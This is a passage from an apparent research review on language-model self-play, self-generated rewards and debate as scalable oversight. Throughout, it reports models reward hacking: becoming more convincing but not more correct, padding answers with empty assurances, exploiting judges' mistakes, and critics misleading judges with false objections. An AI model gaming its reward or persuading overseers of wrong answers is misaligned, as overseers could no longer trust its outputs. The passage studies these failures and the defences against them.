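Outside material can also make the problems more varied. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each model produced. Without any examples, the best model produced the equivalent of 12 kinds. When the prompts drew on a set of 175 human-written instructions, the figure rose to 29.1, compared with 20 for the set itself. The measure covers variety of meaning and doesn't show that the extra questions are good for training.

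Other systems take the content of their problems from documents. SPICE (*Self-Play in Corpus Environments*, 2025) is one of several systems that ground their problems in real data, according to Bailey and colleagues. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives the model a search engine. The proposer writes questions and their answers. Some questions require several searches in a row, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's birthplace. The solver learns to search and to reason about what it finds. As it improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, so it moves on to questions that need more searches.

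The proposer in such a system can write a question without already having the answer, much as a programmer can write a program without knowing its output. When the question is based on a page that the solver can't see, the answer comes from the page. In Schaul's terms, the system is then no longer closed, and it can learn facts that its model didn't already contain, such as the measured bias of a particular coin, if somebody has written it down.

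But checking an answer against a document is less reliable than checking it by running a program. The proposer may misread the document or write a question with several good answers, and the document itself may be wrong. A search engine can find other documents on the same subject, but they help only if they don't all repeat the same mistake.

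## Language models that grade their own answers

A model can train by reinforcement learning without a program, rule or document to check its answers, as long as it supplies its own reward. R-Zero did this for maths questions by using the solver's most common answer as the label. The three main forms of such rewards are agreement among the model's answers, its confidence in an answer, and its judgement after reading an answer.

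### Votes, confidence and verdicts

Suppose a model answers a maths question eight times and gives the answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Under majority voting, the five answers of 12 each earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. Training makes the rewarded answers more probable, and the updated model's majority answer then determines the rewards on each of the next questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 16 questions per step and 32 answers to each.

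A confidence reward can score a single answer. The model gives a probability to every token it writes, and the simplest reward multiplies these together. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 then scores 0.36. Another version averages the logarithms:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The same answer scores −0.34. Other versions use the probabilities of all possible next tokens and give more reward when a few tokens have most of the probability.

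To grade an answer, a program puts the question and the finished answer into a new prompt and asks a judge model whether the answer is correct. The judge can be the model in training, a frozen copy of it, or a different model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses the logarithm of the probability that the judge outputs "Yes" as the grade. Other systems ask the judge for a score and accept every answer that scores above a threshold.

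### Why the results improve at first

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that votes and confidence rewards all sharpen the model, making more common the answers it already prefers. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let $p$ be the probability of the answer that wins the vote. With the usual penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the ideal update changes this probability to

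$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

The probabilities of all other answers shrink by the same factor. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and various wrong answers otherwise. Three ideal updates raise the probability of the right answer to 64%, 83% and then 93%, though a real training step goes only part of the way to the ideal update. A vote among many attempts would have picked out the right answer before training, and training makes a single attempt usually enough.

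If the favourite, at 40%, is wrong and the right answer has 30%, the same three updates raise the wrong answer to 93% and cut the right one to 3.5%. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly finds that training on majority votes drives the probability of the favoured answer to 1 whether or not it is right.

The sharpening analysis tested how often this kind of training corrects a mistake by training a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start.

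But training on one problem can also help with another. In another test, the model trained separately on six problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong, and each time it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The formula can't explain this, because it treats every question separately.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers an explanation. Each training step adds up the changes to the model's weights from hundreds of questions. Correct votes push the weights partly in a common direction, perhaps because sound reasoning shares some features across problems, while wrong votes mostly push in unrelated directions. The common part of the total grows in proportion to the number of questions, but the unrelated part grows only with the square root of that number. If each question contributes a common push of 1 and an unrelated push of 5, both parts total 25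 after 25 questions, but after 400 questions the common part is 400 and the unrelated part is 100.

In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update raised the estimated chance of a correct answer on 82% of them. Flipping 30% of the true labels at random made the update smaller but, on average, didn't change its direction. That direction was lost when the same share was flipped by a fixed rule, which marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. Majority voting should therefore tolerate many scattered mistakes but fail on shared ones, such as a common misconception. Updates from majority votes and from true labels pointed the same way at every stage the study examined, but the model trained on true labels still finished ahead on new problems.

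### Why the results get worse later

Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on three sets of problems, using the majority vote among its own answers in place of the true answers. The model's accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. On two of the sets, the method matched training on the true answers. On the third and hardest, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a run with true answers kept improving. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Solvers that trained on agreement without a data gate collapsed in a similar way.

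*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for wrong answers. When asked how much sucrose a certain solution needs, the model reached the correct figure of 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, its reasoning contained the right formula, but its final answer was again 0. Both answers got the full reward because all the other attempts also ended in 0.

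He and colleagues compared five self-made rewards and varied the training settings. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable setup with majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Multiplying probabilities led to very short answers. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 score 0.49, but ten tokens with probabilities of 0.9 score only 0.35.
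- The two rewards that average over tokens led to repetition. If ten tokens average −0.5 and the model adds 90 predictable repeats at −0.01 each, the average rises to −0.06.
- Majority voting and a reward for concentrated probabilities declined more slowly.

Over 600 steps, training by majority vote never led to collapse on 32 or 128 problems, but always did on 512 or more. Even training on 32 problems for which nearly all the votes were wrong improved the model's results on other tests. Small sets probably avoid collapse because a model can memorize a few dozen answers without changing much else, whereas with a constant supply of new problems, the easiest way to make every vote agree is to give every problem the same answer. Test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it is about to answer, is therefore fairly safe, though Shafayat and colleagues found that it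 did only slightly better than a simple vote.

They also tried three ways to avoid the collapse. First, they held back 1% of the problems, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Second, they took all the votes from the untrained model and kept those labels fixed, which made training stable and worked about as well. Third, they used only the easiest third of the problems, which prevented collapse for three passes and came close to the results of training on the full set with true answers. This third method needs no answer key, because the size of the majority can be used to identify the easy problems, but it removes the problems from which a model might learn the most.

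How long a model can train on its own votes can indicate how much it would gain from training on true answers. He and colleagues counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were right. The counts for seven models ranged from 14 to 195, and the models with higher counts also gained more from training on true answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training.

A model's verdicts on its own answers can work better than votes or confidence when checking is much easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, a player has to search for an expression that combines some given numbers to equal a target, but can check it with arithmetic alone. A small model that judged its own expressions kept improving, while the same model with a confidence reward did much worse. The judge's accuracy dropped after about 200 steps, apparently because the model was exploiting the judge's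 mistakes, and then recovered. The result also depended on how well the judge could follow instructions. A base model learned with only one of two prompts for the verdict, while an instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

### More convincing answers

Answers to most reasoning problems are harder to check than a Countdown expression. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what a model learns when its only reward is its own verdict on its answers. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems with known answers. The main model, Qwen3-4B, had to give a final answer and a short justification in a fixed format, with its reasoning mode switched off.

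In each of two rounds, the model gave four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Training made the accepted answers more probable than the rejected ones. Zhou calls this self-play because one model both writes and judges, although the two roles don't compete.

A separate program compared the final answers with the answer key. Neither the model nor the judge had access to the key, and the comparison was not used in training. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. The judge–truth gap, the difference between these shares, therefore ended at about 0.74.

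The number of wrong answers hardly changed, but the judge accepted more of them. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more, so the answers must have become more convincing. Zhou found that the accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly set out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. As a control, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key and kept everything else the same. The gap then hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 0.03, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

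### The largest possible gap

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a total share of

$$P = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the judge–truth gap:

$$P-a = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a.$$

The inequality holds because $f$ can't exceed 1 and $am$ can't be negative. The judge can overstate the model's accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers.

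Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036. The formula gives $P$ = 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which is the measured value, so the gap was 0.51. After training, accuracy was 0.202, so the gap could be at most 0.798. The measured gap was about 92% of that maximum.

Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but it follows from the definitions, so no experiment could contradict it. The experiments show how close training comes to it. The bounds in this table use accuracy before training, because training hardly changed it:

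| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning off, maths | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, reasoning off, maths | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, reasoning on, maths | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The test conditions partly explain the gap of 0.74. Zhou deliberately switched off reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the model could reason, it got most answers right and the gap was less than an eighth as large. On the factual questions, the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted. All the policies were small, with at most 14 billion weights, and the main questions were easy.

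A small gap doesn't mean the judge is good, though. With reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small because there were few wrong answers. On recent programming problems, a model with 1.7 billion weights solved only about 30% even with normal reasoning, and its judge–truth gap was 0.28 before any training. When Zhou had the judge pick the best of 16 programs for each problem, the gap between its acceptance rate and the test results reached 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A stronger model would presumably have the same difficulty on problems that are hard for it.

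With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the inflation appeared in three of five runs. A Llama model showed less of it because its judge was stricter from the start.

### Other judges accept the same mistakes

If the model had merely learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge would catch the errors. Zhou therefore gave the answers to other models, which had played no part in the training:

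| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row shows a panel of models from three families, which rejects an answer if any one of them rejects it. The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. It accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run, the lowest rate of three runs, which averaged 65%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% in this run.

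When the panel's verdict was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-weight judge that had no part in the reward rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change. Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If so, making an answer look more plausible will raise its chances with every judge, and no way of combining their votes can prevent this if an extra "accept" never counts against an answer.

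### Making the judge answer first

Even when told to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject when uncertain, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. Zhou then required it to write down its own final answer before comparing that answer with the model's, and to accept only if the two matched. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, although it could see the model's answer throughout. Hiding the model's answer until the judge had finished gave almost the same result on the full test, and the judge still accepted 97% of the right answers.

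If the judge really works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. With $s$ as the judge's own accuracy on these questions, this gives

$$f \le 1-s.$$

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it graded answers by solving each problem independently, it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The 1.2% acceptance rate is well below that limit because two wrong answers seldom match. The 71.9% rate under the plain instruction is about ten times the limit, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently in that case.

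The judge's 93% also shows how artificial the task was, since the same model got only 20% right when it had to answer without reasoning. Extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement, because in the runs with Gemma, the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 tokens, while a judge that scored an answer directly could write up to 256.

When Zhou used the second judge's verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This stopped the false gains but hardly changed the model's accuracy, at least in two short rounds.

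How well this works also depends on the judge's ability. In the test with 16 programs, having the judge write a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-weight judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-weight judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou also assumes that the judge and writer don't share the same errors, which is doubtful when they are copies of one model. And a judge that accepts only what it can derive itself will reject correct answers beyond its ability, so this reward can make the judge more reliable at what it can already do but can't identify a discovery.

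### A few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts also trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K with its own verdict as the reward. At first, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly as fast as with the true answers. The different outcome is less surprising given that their model could write out its reasoning and, as a base model, had a lot to gain from using what it already knew. When right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, rewarding the model with its own verdict can make right answers more common, as a vote can.

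When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model had begun to pad its answers with empty assurances that they were the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the final answer many times. High accuracy therefore gives no lasting protection, because the bound of $1-a$ is small only while the model is accurate and grows again if training makes the model worse. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

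Next they put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for a small share of the questions. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of questions and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%. On those questions, the judge only had to compare the model's answer with the correct one, so empty assurances no longer worked.

The logarithm in the reward may help to explain why an answer key for only one question in a hundred is enough. Suppose a trick raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 on 99 questions. It gains 0.041 on each, or 4.1 in total. If the trick produces a wrong answer to the one question where the judge has the key, and the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.001, the loss is 6.9. A reward of 0 or 1 would not penalize a single failure so heavily, so one question in a hundred might not be enough with that reward.

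The experiment covered one set of easy maths problems, so 1% may not be enough elsewhere. The labelled questions also have to resemble the rest. True answers to arithmetic problems would probably not stop a model from using empty assurances in legal advice, since it could learn to use them only there. Still, the result suggests that a developer who can check a small random sample should do so. Shafayat and colleagues' early stopping also needed true answers for 1% of the problems, but only to decide when to stop.

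### Instructions without an answer key

An essay has no final answer that a program could match, so voting across attempts and hidden audits are impossible, and a judge gains little from writing its own essay first. Yu and colleagues found in their survey that self-play research concentrates on tasks with verifiable answers and has largely neglected open-ended ones.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write instructions as the proposer and answer them as the solver. An outside reward model scored the answers. The solver's reward was this score and the proposer's was its negative, so the proposer did best by finding instructions that the solver answered badly.

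In some runs the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when nobody had asked for code. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score, from 0 to 7, to the rewards for both roles. A frozen copy of the model gave this score for clear instructions and helpful answers, and training then stayed stable.

GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers to a standard set of instructions against the original model's answers. The original model would win a third of the time against itself, since a third of comparisons would be ties. The self-trained version won 40.6%, and a version trained on existing instructions won 40.9%. Adding self-play to the second version raised its win rate to 43.1%, with large gains on conversational questions and losses on some others, including typical chatbot requests. "Data-free" here means only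 that the system needed no instructions from people, since the reward model had learned from preference data. Kuba and colleagues say the quality of the reward model's judgment limits what the method can achieve.

*SCOPE* (2026) describes itself as the first data-free self-play system for open-ended tasks, including research reports, complex questions and writing. It reports that the gains carry over to other open-ended tasks.

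### Changing the standard for good writing

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) let a model judge its own stories without an outside reward model. They reasoned that recognizing the better of two stories is easier than writing it. To test this, they had a model compare several of its own stories and pick the best. GPT-5.2 preferred the pick to a single story more than half the time, and more often when the model had more stories to choose from.

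A fixed checklist still led to reward hacking. The model's score rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not steadily improve when compared with the original model's. Training on one criterion, such as a coherent plot, kept improving that criterion, but the stories as a whole improved for only about 100 steps and then got worse.

Motwani and colleagues therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the model compares each pair. A story's score on a criterion is the fraction of its seven comparisons that it wins. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. This gives the model less time to exploit any one criterion before the reward changes, and because the stories compete with each other, they can't all get the maximum score.

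With this method, a 4-billion-weight model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, shown in random order, and preferred the new model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. The automatic judges gave less consistent results. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new stories in 59% of direct comparisons, but scored them slightly lower than the old ones on a fixed scale (40.0 against 40.8 out of 100).

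The same method improved the model's score for health advice by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed checklist. But the researchers derived their 13 training criteria from the test's marking scheme, so the training closely matched the test. In both cases, people had to supply the criteria. The model graded how well an answer met them but could not check whether they were the right ones.

### Turning writing into a game with a checkable answer

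*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, based on a party game in which players try to identify a spy. Five copies of a model summarize the same document, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text missing. All five then read the summaries and vote on who the spy is. Because the program assigned the role, it can check each vote against the right answer and reward it accordingly.

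The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they receive. If the spy gets $m_u$ votes and the other four get $\bar m$ on average, the spy's reward is $-\beta(m_u-\bar m)$, and another writer with $m_j$ votes gets

$$\frac{\beta}{4}(m_u-\bar m)-\lambda(m_j-\bar m).$$

Suppose $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the spy gets three votes, and two of the other writers get one each. The average $\bar m$ is 0.5, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The two writers with one vote receive 0.125 each, and the two with none receive 1.125 each. The five rewards add up to zero.

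For stories, the spy sees only part of the writing prompt. Ten doctoral students ranked stories for 400 prompts, and they ranked the trained 4-billion-weight model's stories above the original model's for 80% of one set of prompts and 85% of another. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the method did about as well as training with GPT-4o as the judge, winning 48% to 49% of the time against it. Playing the game with maths texts made the model worse at writing, with a win rate of only 41% against the original, so the game has to suit the task.

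The game has ground truth about who the spy was, but not about how good the writing is. Identifying the spy is closely linked to judging quality in summarization, because omitting a fifth of a report makes a summary worse, but a story based on four fifths of a prompt can be excellent. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o also gave lower rankings to writers who received more votes, but they checked this in only 100 games of each kind, and longer training could weaken the link.

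### Policy advice

None of these experiments tested policy advice, where readers' preferences are a weaker guide to quality than they are for stories. Readers' enjoyment is a large part of what makes a story good, but rents may rise even if readers find advice on rent control convincing. A checklist could include whether the advice considers the effect on new building, but a model could satisfy that item with a confident and mistaken forecast.

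Some parts of such advice have answers that can be checked. A program can check the arithmetic, a person can look up the cited figures, and a developer can test the model's forecasts on past policies whose results it hasn't seen. A hidden audit like Zhou's could cover these parts, and the experiment with 1% of true answers suggests that even a few checks in training might help. The effect of a new policy can be measured only after somebody adopts it, and even then it is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. How to weigh today's tenants against future ones is partly a question of values, so no measurement will settle it. On these points, a rising score from the model's own judge could mean that the advice is better or only more persuasive.

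## Debate and tournaments before a judge who cannot check

When a model trains on its own verdicts, its wrong answers can become more convincing because nobody has a reason to point out the mistakes. Debate gives a second copy of the model that reason. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two copies each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know far less than either copy, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so the copies can train by self-play as AlphaZero did, with the judge's verdict in place of the rules of Go. After training, users need only the opening answer.

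### Why a lie might lose

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by being honest, because an opponent of equal ability will expose any lie.

In an example from the paper, a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument down to a point that the judge can settle, rather than listing all the merits of the two places. A debater who changes the subject loses.

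Suppose Alice claims, in a debate with Bob, that there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576 (2²⁰), when there are 82,025. The judge asks her how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then gives counts for each half of that range, and the process repeats. After 20 splits, only one number is left, and her claim about whether it is prime must be false. The judge has only had to check some additions and test one number.

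Irving and colleagues compare debate with the classes that computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. They replace the judge with a program, $H$, that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If somebody else supplies an answer and the judge only has to check it, the class is NP. If an opponent may also reply, Alice wins on question $q$ when

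$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when she can make some statement $x$ that convinces the judge whatever reply $y$ Bob makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since no real model plays perfectly and people are not programs.

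"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, and each named a digit, one truthfully and the other falsely. They then took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the players, the honest player won for 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won for 74.4%. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them.

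### Errors that nobody can find

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 difficult steps. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither of them can tell which. If there is one error and Bob has to name it, he has a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing correctly. To the judge, the debate looks just like one in which Alice is honest and Bob is making groundless objections. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments came up in the debates between people that she studied.

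In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest side can win with polynomial computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which gives up much of the advantage of following only one line of argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single line of debate but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. If neither can find a fault in the probabilities, Bob wins.

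In the example, Bob can give every step a 99.9% probability of being right. Alice can't give more accurate probabilities, because she doesn't know where the error is either. Bob's probabilities are compatible with a false conclusion. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, but the argument as a whole has no chance of being right.

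A sound argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps can fail in the same way. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. Suppose any 600 of her 1,000 steps would be enough. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, one step is wrong on average, so the chance that more than 400 are wrong is at most 1 in 401. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to a programmer who supplies so many tests that no single one is decisive.

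The paper proves that an honest prover with a stable argument wins, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computing. The second result doesn't require stability, so the method errs towards rejecting true claims. The first version defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors.

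The proofs describe how good players would play, but training may not produce such players. *When Debate Fails*, a 2026 paper on an attempt to train language models to play this game, reports that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that gave the judge no information. This was only one implementation, but the result resembles Pollack and Blair's mediocre stable states.

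### Debate against a single adviser

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. In many of them, researchers assign that model the wrong answer half the time.

Akbir Khan and co-authors (2024) tested debate with questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debate led to more correct verdicts than consultancy, and its advantage grew as the debaters became more skilful. In 2024, Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images, where the gains were smaller. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate also helps less when the judge can see the text. Part of its benefit in the earlier experiments therefore came from giving the judge evidence, not from better checking.

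In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to argue both sides of questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the stories that the debaters quoted. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the program played out the debate from both. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for. The training did not use the correct answers, but the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training an adviser to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

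Arnesen and colleagues also tested what part of a debate helps the judge:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's gain over a single adviser came from the judge hearing both sides, and replies to the opponent added at most two points. Judges reached equally accurate verdicts in single-round debates, where neither side could reply. This fits poorly with the theory that debate works because debaters refute each other. But training against an opponent did change what the model learned. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while the trained adviser quoted 70% fewer and repeated itself.

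Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden text, so their judges could see the whole programming problem or logic puzzle, along with a stronger model's answer and a critic's view of it. The critic was free to agree with the answer. Debate clearly beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. For those three pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers with debate.

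In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, when there was no critic, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, apparently relying on the critic's opinion instead of checking. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Again, one criticism helped as much as a longer exchange.

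Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers work through their differences step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, but two stronger judges did about 3% worse.

### Does an opponent prevent reward hacking?

Only Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters in these tests, and training is when a model learns to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model played Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If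 six votes went to Alice, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

Without Bob, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a criticism | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

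The two extra points close about 45% of the gap to training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not later decline. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

This worked only because the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs his criticisms grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, though it may also have cut useful explanations. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Adding an opponent therefore doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge, since Bob is under the same pressure as Alice.

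### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a mistaken view of the general topic. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

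People evidently changed their minds in the right direction, but it is less certain that they ended up more accurate than a coin toss. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right after the debate. If all 92 had guessed, the chance of at least 53 being right would have been about 9%.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all the judges were copies of one model, a minority with the right answer yielded more often than a minority with the wrong one. In panels of different models, a minority with the wrong answer yielded more often. Whether truth has an advantage in an argument seems to depend on the judges.

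### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Google's Co-Scientist uses debate to choose between scientific hypotheses, which have no answer key. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that all run on Gemini. A scientist states a goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain cancer. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts. Others review the hypotheses, and a ranking agent pairs them off in a tournament. For leading hypotheses, it simulates a multi-turn scientific debate before deciding which is better, while weaker ones get a shorter comparison. Further agents combine or revise the leaders, and the new versions also compete. Gemini's weights don't change, but a summary of what won and lost is added to the agents' later prompts.

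Each hypothesis enters with an Elo rating of 1,200. In the usual Elo system, the winner of a match gains the points that the loser gives up, and beating a higher-rated opponent earns more. Here the ranking agent decides who won, whereas in chess the rules do. The ratings also compare hypotheses only with each other, so one would come first even if all of them were false.

Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. The later ones may have been better, but the agents also had more feedback on which arguments won, so some of the rise could come from the hypotheses being more persuasive. Gottweis and colleagues note that the rating is not based on independent ground truth.

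Co-Scientist was run on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to test whether its tournament ratings track correctness. Answers with higher ratings were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. This is evidence that the tournament can pick out good answers, but only for questions experts can already answer.

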